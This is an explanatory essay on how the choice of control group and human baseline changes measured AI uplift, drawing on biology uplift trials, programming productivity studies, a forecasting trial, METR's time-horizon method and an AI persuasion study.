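Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ChatGPT o1 to five Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience, and only the internet to five others. Three people with ChatGPT completed the task on the first attempt, compared with one without it. If ChatGPT had no effect, a split at least this favourable to it would still occur 26% of the time. The paper reports that four people with ChatGPT and three without it had succeeded after a second attempt,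 but only one more control succeeded on that attempt, which makes the control total two. Because of this one-person discrepancy, the ratio of successes after two attempts could be either 1.3 or 2. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the control group's results more, since more of its members failed the first time.

The largest gains come from tests done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten alternated between working with and without AI, and the other 47 either had AI throughout or never had it. Across all the problems, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

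These tests don't measure laboratory work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that existing tests arguably miss important physical obstacles, and that trials with people doing physical tasks are probably necessary to answer sceptics. Written tests can also put the control group at a disadvantage because, as OpenAI pointed out, people using the internet don't always write down every relevant detail they find, while language models produce long, detailed answers. Some of the measured gain in completeness may therefore come from differences in how much each group writes down.

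### Why ratios mislead at low success rates

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the document it published with the model, reported the trial's result as a ratio to the control group's score. The size of such a ratio depends heavily on how well the control group did. If AI helped 20 more people in every 1,000 succeed at a task, a success rate of 2% would double to 4%, while a rate of 40% would rise to 42%, a relative increase of only 5%.

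The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the control group's also has a ceiling, which is lower when more of the control group succeed. If 2% of the control group succeed, the ratio can be at most 50. In cell culture, 55.3% of the control group succeeded, so the ratio would have been only about 1.8 even if everyone in the AI group had succeeded.

| Trial and task | Without AI | With AI | Difference, in points | Ratio |
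|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |
| Hong and colleagues, cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.5 | 1.25 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, first attempt | 20% | 60% | +40 | 3.0 |
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues, virology questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 | 5.4 |
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues, pathogen questions | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 | 4.0 |

AI helped more on the pathogen questions than on the virology questions when measured by the difference in scores, but less when measured by the ratio. The paper calls the fourfold rise on the pathogen questions its most extreme case, though the ratio for the virology questions is higher. The ratio for cell culture is modest, but its gain of 13.5 points is larger than the gain on the virology questions would have been if AI had tripled the score.

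Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.42 has the same problem when people quote it alone. It would add about 3 percentage points to a success rate of 6.6% and 23 to a rate of 55.3%.

Reading an odds ratio as a ratio of accuracies can exaggerate uplift further. Zhang, Knight and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but they label the interval as one for an odds ratio. Odds are successes divided by failures, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, which is an accuracy of 18%. Accuracy therefore rose by 13 points, or a factor of about 3.6. The gap between the two measures grows with the starting success rate. From 50%, the same odds ratio would raise accuracy to 81%, a factor of only 1.6.

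A ratio would mean even less for OpenAI's scale, because the scale starts at 1. A rise from 2 to 3 looks like a 50% gain, but if OpenAI had numbered the same grades from 0 to 9, the same improvement would be a rise from 1 to 2, which is a doubling.

Ratios are also sensitive to luck in the control group. Suppose nine people without AI average 25% on a graded plan and nine with AI average 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 points in each group. The ratio is 2.4, with a 95% interval from about 1.4 to 4.2, and most of that uncertainty comes from the control group because its score is the denominator. If one of the nine controls had scored 85% instead of 22%, the control average would be 32% and the ratio 1.9. If a developer had set its threshold for concern at twice the control score, the first ratio would have crossed it but the second would not.

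Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because these leave the most room for uplift. A difference between the groups is then easier to see, provided that people with AI can do the task. But the ratio of success rates becomes useless, because if nobody in the control group succeeds, a single success with AI makes it infinite. Hong and colleagues' trial shows that a task can also be too hard for both groups.

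Ratios can help analysts estimate AI's effect outside a trial. A trial simplifies the real task, so its success rates don't measure how often a real attempt would succeed. But if AI multiplied the chance of success by about the same factor in the trial and outside it, analysts could apply that factor to their own estimate of the real chance without AI. This is a large assumption, and it can't hold when success rates are already high. The control group must also resemble people outside the trial, at least in what they can look up.

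### How strong an internet-only group is

Search engines now answer many questions with AI, so a control group with ordinary internet access would also have AI. OpenAI disqualified control participants who used any generative AI, including features built into search engines. Hong and colleagues used firewalls to block chatbots and AI summaries. Zhang, Knight and colleagues had controls use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI overview. An internet-only group therefore has something close to the internet of a few years ago, a weaker baseline than what most people use today.

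Some controls may use AI anyway. One of the specialists whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with drug trials, where patients in the control group probably can't get the drug. If AI helps everyone who uses it by the same amount, then

Measured difference = (share of the AI group using AI − share of the control group using AI) × effect of using AI

If 90% of the AI group and 20% of the control group use AI, the trial will measure only 70% of the effect. A small share of the people to whom OpenAI gave GPT-4 never used it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, four of the 76 controls admitted using AI, in at most a quarter of their sessions. Even if those four had used it in every session, the measured difference would have shrunk by only about 5%, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. So AI use by the controls doesn't explain the weak result, unless many more of them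 used it without admitting it.

Hong and colleagues gave all participants laptops for the trial and forbade them to study the tasks, or use AI for them, outside the sessions. This protects the comparison but makes the control group weaker than a determined person at home, who could read all evening. Neither group could post questions on forums or message anyone, which probably hurt the controls more because the AI group could ask a chatbot instead. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the controls became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the people who had AI became less convinced that it did.

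Training participants raises the same issue as tuning a forecasting system. Everyone in Hong and colleagues' trial took a four-hour course on using language models before the random assignment, but only the AI group could then use what it had learned. The controls got no matching course on how to find and judge a laboratory protocol. Four hours may also have been too little for the AI group. Many of its members never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and in the computer tests the best models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. Better training could therefore increase the measured uplift if given to the AI group, or reduce it if given to the controls.

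Paying participants for good results encourages them to keep trying, but also gives them a reason to cheat. Zhang, Knight and colleagues paid most participants in the written tasks by the hour, with no reward for good results, and argue that this left little reason to cheat. Without such a reward, participants also had less reason to persist, and AI looks better when the control group gives up early. Paskov and colleagues note that performance incentives are more realistic but give the control group a motive to break the rules. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour and added a bonus for completing the protocol.

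When AI only saves time, a time limit can turn that saving into a difference in success rates. Suppose a task takes ten hours without AI and six with it. Under an eight-hour limit, everyone with AI succeeds and everyone without it fails, but under a twelve-hour limit both groups succeed. OpenAI's five-hour limit probably had little effect, because only two of the 100 participants failed to finish and the median time was about three hours. In Hong and colleagues' trial, more people might have completed the core sequence if the study had run longer, but it is unclear whether the gap between the groups would have widened or narrowed.

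The control group's knowledge also affects the measured uplift. Experts start higher, which leaves less room for improvement, but they can also ask the AI better questions and recognise its wrong answers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. However, the experts were working under time pressure, with only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

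On one benchmark in the same study, both groups received a published paper that was central to the task, and the controls scored 58.2% against 53.4% for the group with AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues suspect that this happened because participants only had to read the right source, not find it. That explanation is plausible but unproven, since the benchmark had other problems, including a missing section of the instructions. If it is right, part of the uplift on the other benchmarks came from AI helping people find sources, and better search skills could have provided some of that uplift without AI.

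### No AI or the models already public

Researchers disagree about whether the control group should have no AI or the AI that anyone can already use. The usual argument for an internet-only group now supports letting the group use existing AI. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the right comparison is the most easily accessible alternative, "in this case, the internet". *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), quotes a definition of uplift relative to "status quo tools". For many people, a free chatbot is now both the status quo and the most accessible alternative. If a developer refuses someone access to a new model, that person will probably use an older model, not a search engine with its AI features switched off.

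The main argument against giving the control group existing AI is that the baseline rises with every release. Suppose 10% of novices can do a task without AI and each new model adds 3 percentage points. A developer that acts only when a model beats its predecessor by 5 points will never act, even though the success rate reaches 28% after six releases. Paskov and colleagues quote a specialist who calls this the "boiling frog" problem. Anthropic uses the same image in the Opus 4 system card, where it compares the model's score on a set of biology questions with the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7's. The scores were similar, but Anthropic declined to treat this as strong evidence of safety.

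The two controls also need very different numbers of people. The table uses the same invented success rates and the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Control group | Success in the control group | Success with the new model | Difference, in points | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | 28% | 18 | about 70 |
| Previous model | 25% | 28% | 3 | about 3,400 |

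No biology trial has come close to 3,400 people per group. A trial of realistic size with an existing-AI control will therefore usually find no significant uplift from a gradual improvement, however large the total effect of AI has become. Such a result would help a developer that wants to release the model, so it needs an interval showing how large an effect the trial could have missed.

The right control depends on the decision. A government considering how much to spend on defences against misuse needs the no-AI comparison, because it has to deal with the total effect of all the models in circulation. A regulator writing one rule for every developer needs it too, since otherwise each developer could point to the others' models as the baseline. A developer deciding whether withholding a particular model would prevent any harm needs to compare it with what people could use instead. That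 means public models with their existing safeguards, or downloadable models whose weights nobody can recall. An older model that its developer could still withdraw is a weaker justification for releasing a new one.

Anthropic's trials, in which Claude had no safeguards, are meant to inform a different decision, whether a model needs strong safeguards at all. They estimate how much help the safeguards would have to block, which may be far more than an ordinary customer could get. An internet-only control is reasonable for that purpose even when chatbots are widely available, because the company wants to know how much the model can help a novice, not only how much more it helps than the previous model.

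*Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of part of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a written trial that compared the new model with both an older model and a control group. People using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, 35% fewer than the 6.6 made by people using Claude Opus 4.6. On a separate measure, the control group scored 0.27 and an "agentic" version of Mythos Preview scored 0.68, which is 0.41 higher, or 2.5 times as high. Because the two comparisons use different measures, they don't show how much of the gain over the control group was already available from Opus 4.6. The agentic version's higher score may also reflect a more capable set-up, not only a better model.

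An existing-AI control goes out of date quickly. Two new models came out during Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial, and the AI group got access to both. If the control group had been using public models, the researchers would have had to either update them partway through or measure uplift over models that people were already abandoning. The results appeared six months after the trial ended, and by then either control would have been out of date. A no-AI control is less realistic, but it changes more slowly, so researchers can use it to compare models released years apart. Recruiting for one may become harder, because people who rely on AI every day may refuse to join a trial that could take it away, as some programmers already have.

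## Trials of AI help in programming and forecasting

Two well-known trials of AI help for programmers had opposite results. A 2022 trial found that AI cut the time for a small task by more than half, and a 2025 trial found that it made real tasks take 19% longer. The people in the control conditions and the work they were doing explain more of the difference than the strength of the models does. The AI in the 2025 trial was nearly three years newer and far more capable, so model strength can't explain why it helped less.

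### A small task and a familiar codebase

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) tested GitHub Copilot, which then suggested code as a programmer typed. They asked 95 freelancers to write a toy web server and gave 45 of them Copilot. The other 50 could use anything else, including search engines and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a saving of 56% (95% interval, 21% to 89%).

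The task suited Copilot unusually well. The program was short and self-contained, and a submission counted as finished once it passed twelve automatic tests. Nobody in the control group had the advantage of already knowing the code. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 after two and a half hours, which rewarded speed but not maintainable code.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects where they had an average of five years' experience. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The control was therefore the same developer working on other tasks without AI. Developers could still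 use search engines for these tasks, and some of those had AI features. When AI was allowed, most developers chose the Cursor code editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI condition. Becker and colleagues could correct for this because the developers had estimated how long each task would take before learning its condition.

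The same AI can speed up one person and slow down another. Suppose a task takes 70 minutes with AI, most of it spent writing instructions and checking the result. A programmer who would need 160 minutes alone saves 56% of the time, while one who knows the code and would need only 60 minutes takes 17% longer. The expert would probably also check the AI's work faster, so the real difference would be smaller. Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed developers more on tasks they knew better, which gives some support to this explanation, but they caution that the trial was too small to establish causes from subsets of the data.

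*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) attributes the opposite results to task complexity. That is also plausible, and the two trials can't be used to distinguish between the explanations. They also differed in how participants were paid and in what counted as finished, since METR's developers had to satisfy their projects' reviewers as well as get the code to work.

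Developers' own impressions were a poor substitute for a control group, because anyone who reports a speedup is comparing a task they did with one they only imagine doing. Developers in METR's trial expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. Participants in the Copilot trial instead underestimated the productivity gain, putting it at 35% on average. The controls, who had only watched a one-minute demonstration, gave the same average as the people who had used Copilot.

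### When developers won't work without AI

In August 2025 METR began a follow-up with newer tools and 57 developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports the results but considers them unreliable.

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the 16 who returned, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
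| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later results is clearly different from zero. The change from +19% to −18% is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a swing that large only about 2% of the time if the two estimates were independent. But the ten who returned chose to do so and may not represent the original 16.

METR's main worry is that some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

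Random assignment can't correct for developers holding back tasks, because randomization happens after they decide what to submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI would save 10% on six of them and 60% on the other four, so the average saving is 30%. If the developer holds back three of the four tasks that AI helps most, the average for the remaining seven is 17%. The trial would correctly estimate the effect on the submitted tasks but understate the average saving across all ten by almost half.

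Abandoning tasks after the coin flip can bias the comparison even for the tasks that developers submitted. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those. If developers mostly give up on the hard ones, the tasks finished without AI are easier than those finished with it, and AI looks slower than it is.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speedup. This is reasonable, but the refusals aren't a clean measure of how useful AI had become, because METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. We also can't infer much about the size of the bias from its direction. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a forum post, starts from a pooled speedup of about 6% and reaches 20% after adjusting for missing tasks and developers, using assumptions deliberately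 chosen to lean high. Even under those assumptions, METR's data aren't evidence that developers work twice as fast.

The developers' unaided work may also have changed. One developer, used to taking an Uber, described working without AI as "like trying to get across the city walking". If people lose practice or start choosing tasks that suit AI, their work without it becomes a weaker baseline every year, and the measured speedup could grow even if the AI doesn't improve. Timing the work has also become harder because developers often switch to another task while an AI agent runs.

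METR has listed several possible redesigns, each with drawbacks. Shorter, better-paid experiments could persuade more people to accept working without AI for a while. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding tasks, but it would replace the familiar, real work that made the 2025 trial informative. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce the temptation to withhold particular tasks, but more people would refuse to join and real effects would be harder to detect. METR also plans to use surveys and records of ordinary work, which don't require anyone to give up AI.

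### Before and after at one company

The simplest way to use such records is to compare output before and after people start using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year. The measure was merged pull requests, sets of code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

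This before-and-after figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company, including new projects and the pressure of the target. He and colleagues had logs of when each developer began using AI, so they could also compare each adopter's change in output with that of coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months, a method called difference-in-differences. If an adopter's output grows by a factor of 1.5 while those coworkers' output grows by a factor of 1.2, the estimated effect of AI is 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25, a gain of 25% instead of 50%.

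| Period | Baseline | Pull requests relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | All active developers in early 2025 | 2.09 |
| April 2026 | The same developers before AI, allowing for one company-wide shift after the announcement | 1.72 |
| April 2026 | The same developers before AI, allowing for changes in every calendar month | 1.46 |
| Average since adoption | The same developers before AI, allowing for one company-wide shift | 1.42 |
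| Average since adoption | The same developers before AI, allowing for changes in every calendar month | 1.22 |
| Average since adoption | Colleagues who hadn't yet adopted AI (two methods) | 1.14 and 1.18 |

The April 2026 figures are higher than the averages partly because the gain grew as developers used the tools, and the averages include their first months. Within each period, a stricter baseline gives a smaller effect. Neither figure in the last row is statistically significant at the 5% level.

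He et al. take 1.46 as their main estimate. They argue that comparing adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted is too strict, because it treats the company's steep rise in pull requests in early 2026 as unrelated to AI, when growing AI use may have caused much of it. This objection is fair, but developers chose when to adopt, and someone who starts using AI in the month a busy project begins will appear to gain from AI even if the project caused the increase. Adopters' output wasn't rising before they started, which is evidence against a gradual trend but doesn't rule out such a coincidence. The evidence that AI raised the number of pull requests is fairly strong, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

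The number of pull requests may also have become a worse measure of work once it was the official target. He and colleagues checked whether developers had split their work into smaller pieces, and found that the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. That growth doesn't rule out splitting, because AI can make code longer without more getting done. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of estimated work when they could use AI, although the tasks took longer.

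Some of the burden fell on reviewers, whose work the measure doesn't count. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68% as the company moved reviewing to automated tools. The company didn't see more changes reversed afterwards, but reversals would reveal only the more obvious mistakes.

Within the same company and with the same tools, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the gain wasn't statistically significant. METR's developers worked in similarly old codebases, which helps to reconcile the two trials. The newer repositories also used more modern programming languages and frameworks, so age may not be the cause.

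A company can get a better control group without asking anyone to give up AI for good. One specialist interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies often introduce tools in phases anyway. If practical limits or a lottery, rather than enthusiasm, decide who goes first, the people still waiting are a good control group. Microsoft and Accenture ran field experiments that assigned Copilot to some developers. According to Lobentanzer, those developers completed 12.9% to 21.8% more pull requests a week at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% more at Accenture. These estimates are imprecise, and many of the developers assigned Copilot didn't use it, which makes its effect look smaller. They are also for an older product, so they don't show that the later gain of 46% is too high.

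### From code written to software released

The choice of outcome measure matters as much as the choice of baseline. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use. It compared developers who took up AI with similar developers, before and after adoption, which is a stronger design than a before-and-after comparison alone. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved changes to the code, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

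The gains were smaller for finished software than for earlier stages of work. In September 2026, MIT Sloan reported that AI users had started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases than developers who didn't use AI. LeadDev, a trade publication that covered the research earlier, put the increase in releases at 20%. By either figure, most of the increase in coding activity didn't reach users as new software. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces but no increase in total usage.

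The difference between 180% and 30% doesn't come from a change of control group, since both figures compare AI users with non-users. Demirer and colleagues explain it with the idea of a weak link. Releasing software also takes human work such as reviewing and deciding what to build, and more code can't easily replace that. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, where zero would mean that neither could replace any of the other. If the two had equal weight, a standard production formula would give

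Output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here C is the amount of coding and H the amount of human work, both set to 1 before AI. Raising C to 2.8, an increase of 180%, would raise output by only 24%, and even unlimited coding would raise it by no more than 26%. The equal weights are invented, but the example shows how a very large gain on one task can produce only a modest gain overall.

Matching can't remove every difference between the groups. Two developers may have been equally active in the past, but one may start using an AI agent because they are about to begin a large project. Some of the 180% rise, and some of the smaller rise in releases, may therefore reflect the developers' plans rather than the tool.

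### A good forecasting assistant and a bad one

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 forecasting trial in which everyone, including the control group, had a chatbot. The paper analysed the forecasts of 991 people recruited online, who predicted six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the dollar-ruble exchange rate and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea.

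| Group | Model | Instructions to the model | Average error | Average error without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | DaVinci-003 | Be helpful but give no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Good assistant | GPT-4 Turbo | Follow the principles of superforecasting | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Bad assistant | GPT-4 Turbo | Be overconfident and neglect base rates | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Schoenegger and colleagues measured each error as the distance from the true value, then divided it by the control group's standard deviation so that they could average across questions. The good assistant cut the error by 24% and the bad one by 28%.

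The trial had no group without AI, so these gains don't measure the benefit of having AI. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that their assistants could have made people forecast worse than they would have alone, though they think this unlikely. They gave the control group a chatbot so that everyone would spend some effort consulting one, which is a sensible precaution, since people who skip that step might rush through the questions. But the control group's chatbot was a weaker model and had also been told not to forecast, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from using a better model and how much from letting it forecast.

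When the researchers asked each assistant directly, the bad assistant's forecast was further from the truth than the good one's on all six questions. It overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the good one. Yet its users' forecasts were about as accurate as those of the good assistant's users, and the small difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.39).

If good and bad advice help equally, the quality of the advice can't explain the gain. Either both assistants provided something else that the control group lacked, or the control group's chatbot made people's forecasts worse. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder. More simply, many participants may not have known roughly how large the right answer was, and either assistant could provide that information.

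The individual questions fit the simpler explanation. On its own, the bad assistant overestimated the number of commercial flights in operation on a given day by 46%, but its users' average error was 0.03, compared with 0.39 in the control group. An estimate that is 46% too high is still very useful to someone whose own guess might be wrong by a factor of a hundred. On the question about the bitcoin network's computing power, many people seem to have confused that number with the price of a bitcoin. The bad assistant's users were less likely to do so, and their median answer was five orders of magnitude higher than the other groups'.

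Medians, which wild guesses barely affect, give a different result from averages. Without the bitcoin question, the median-based error was 0.15 for the control group, 0.11 for the good assistant and 0.28 for the bad one. So the bad assistant improved the average by preventing absurd answers, but made the typical answer worse. Looking up the latest published figure would also have prevented most absurd answers. A control group told to do that would have been much harder to beat, and the good assistant's lead over it might have been small.

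Without the bitcoin question, the assistants' average results also differ, with gains of 41% for the good one and 29% for the bad one (p = 0.024), which suggests that good advice matters. Schoenegger and colleagues excluded the question after seeing the data, so this is weaker evidence than the planned analysis, though their reason is credible. But the bad assistant still achieved about 70% of the good one's improvement, so most of the gain over this control group didn't depend on good forecasting advice.

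A fuller trial would add three groups. One would have no chatbot, to test whether AI helped at all. Another would have the weaker model without the ban on forecasting, to measure how much the ban had worsened the controls' performance. The third would have only the latest figures, to test whether the assistants had offered anything beyond a quick search.

### Any AI, a better AI or one more tool

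As in the biology trials, the gain shrinks when the control group already has AI. If a programming task takes ten hours without AI, seven with last year's model and six with this year's, this year's model saves 40% of the time compared with no AI but 14% compared with last year's model. If adding an autocomplete tool to this year's model then cuts the time to 5.9 hours, the tool saves less than 2%, and a company that bought it expecting to save 40% would be disappointed.

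METR's trials measure the effect of using any AI, because developers in the control condition could use none except what their search engines included. This is the right comparison for judging how far AI has changed programming. The Copilot trial measured the effect of adding Copilot to search engines and Stack Overflow. In 2022 that was close to measuring the effect of any AI, since few programmers had much other AI to use, but a repeat in which the control group kept their current coding agents would probably find very little effect. The study by He and colleagues measured the combined effect of adopting AI and everything the company changed around it, including automated review. The forecasting trial measured the combined effect of providing a better AI and allowing it to forecast.

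A company can't use any of these studies to choose between two coding agents. That choice requires a trial in which every developer has an agent and only the product differs. Developers would probably be much more willing to join such a trial and submit all their tasks, because nobody would have to work without AI. But the difference between two good agents is likely to be small, so the trial would need far more tasks than METR's.

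## Capability tests: human reference times, starting points and elicitation

Randomized trials are slow and expensive, so many claims about AI rest on capability tests instead. In a capability test, an AI system works alone on a set of tasks, and evaluators compare its results with those of people who did the same tasks. The AI looks better than it should if the people were new to the work or had little reason to try hard, and worse if the evaluators put too little effort into elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance.

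### How METR turns human times into a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which a model has a 50% success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon might spend only five minutes on a task that takes a person an hour.

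The calculation has three steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task under a timer. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which a few very slow attempts affect less than they would an ordinary average.
2. The model attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures.

The curve is

Chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

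Here t is the task's length, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. It turns zero into 50%, so the model succeeds half the time when t equals h. If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the odds of success are h/t. A model with a one-hour horizon would then succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

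Human performance enters the formula only through t. Suppose a faster group of people would have finished every task in a fifth of the time. The model's successes would stay the same, but every t, and therefore h, would fall to a fifth of its value. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, which would be 64 minutes if measured against the faster group.

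### Skilled workers who were new to the code

The people METR timed were skilled. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they averaged about five years of relevant experience. But those who did the longer tasks were outside contractors who hadn't seen the code before, while a company's own engineers usually know the code they work on.

Kwa and colleagues compared how long contractors and maintainers took to resolve five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. Where they had times for both groups, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's version still needed changes.

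The AI models did about as well on these issues as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. Adding simple comments to ten files took maintainers less than five minutes, but none of about 30 AI attempts succeeded. If the same ratios held elsewhere, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed only half the time on jobs that a maintainer finishes in 3 to 12 minutes. This fits METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed developers who knew their code well.

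Contractor times are therefore a weak baseline for a company that would otherwise use its own engineers, but a fair one for a company that would otherwise hire a freelancer. The difference between contractors' and engineers' times is very uncertain because it is estimated from only four pairs of times. It is probably smaller on METR's main tasks, which need little background knowledge.

METR's decision to count only successful attempts has the opposite effect. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. Suppose two workers solve a task in two hours, and two others give up but would have needed six. METR would record a length of two hours, while the geometric mean for all four workers would have been about 3.5 hours. The recorded length is shorter than the time a typical worker would need, so it understates the ability of a model that solves the task.

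Many workers probably gave up because of how METR paid them. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others, so abandoning a hard task and starting another could pay better than persisting. Calculated the same way as a model's, the workers' time horizon would be only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't show that a model is more reliable than well-motivated professionals, even though it is longer than these workers' horizon.

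The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how sensitive such a comparison can be to the human baseline. It defines a model's horizon as the task length at which the model's success rate equals that of human workers, instead of the length at which it is 50%. The horizon in the title is about 840,000 years, presumably because the two success rates fall at nearly the same pace as tasks get longer, so they meet only for extremely long tasks. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's workers on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be 36 minutes. The estimated date when AI reaches human level changes much less, from early to late 2026.

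### When a weak baseline changes the trend

That date moves so little because horizons have been growing exponentially. If METR's workers were twice as slow as they should be on every task, every model's measured horizon would be double its true value, but the doubling time would be unchanged. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, so correcting the error would delay any given horizon by about seven months. Correcting a tenfold error would delay it by almost two years.

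An error that varies with the length of the task is worse, because it changes the trend too. Kwa and colleagues found such an error when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with annotators' estimates of how long each would take. Four issues that the annotators put at under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two that they put at one to four hours took two to three hours, within the estimated range.

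Underestimating how long the easy issues take people mainly shortens the horizons of weaker models, since those are the issues they can solve. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks, while the stronger o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes. Progress between them therefore looked much faster on SWE-bench Verified. Horizons there doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this gap, but METR's timings suggest that the human time estimates also explain part of it.

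Estimated human times have become more important as models have improved. In January 2026, METR's tests included 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the other 26. These long tasks matter most for the newest models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR described the latter figure as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

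METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. It allows for the choice of tasks and variation between runs, but not for errors in the human times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tentatively concludes that the results would probably stay within the intervals even if a task's difficulty for AI differed from its length for people. An error shared across tasks would be harder to detect. If METR had overestimated the human times for most of the long tasks by a factor of two, it would have little chance of noticing from five measured times.

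### Debate champions and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger human baseline. The researchers, most of them from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested AI against five groups of people with different skills, preparation and rewards. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or human persuader. The effects below are relative to a chat about a neutral topic.

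| Human persuaders | Preparation and reward | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
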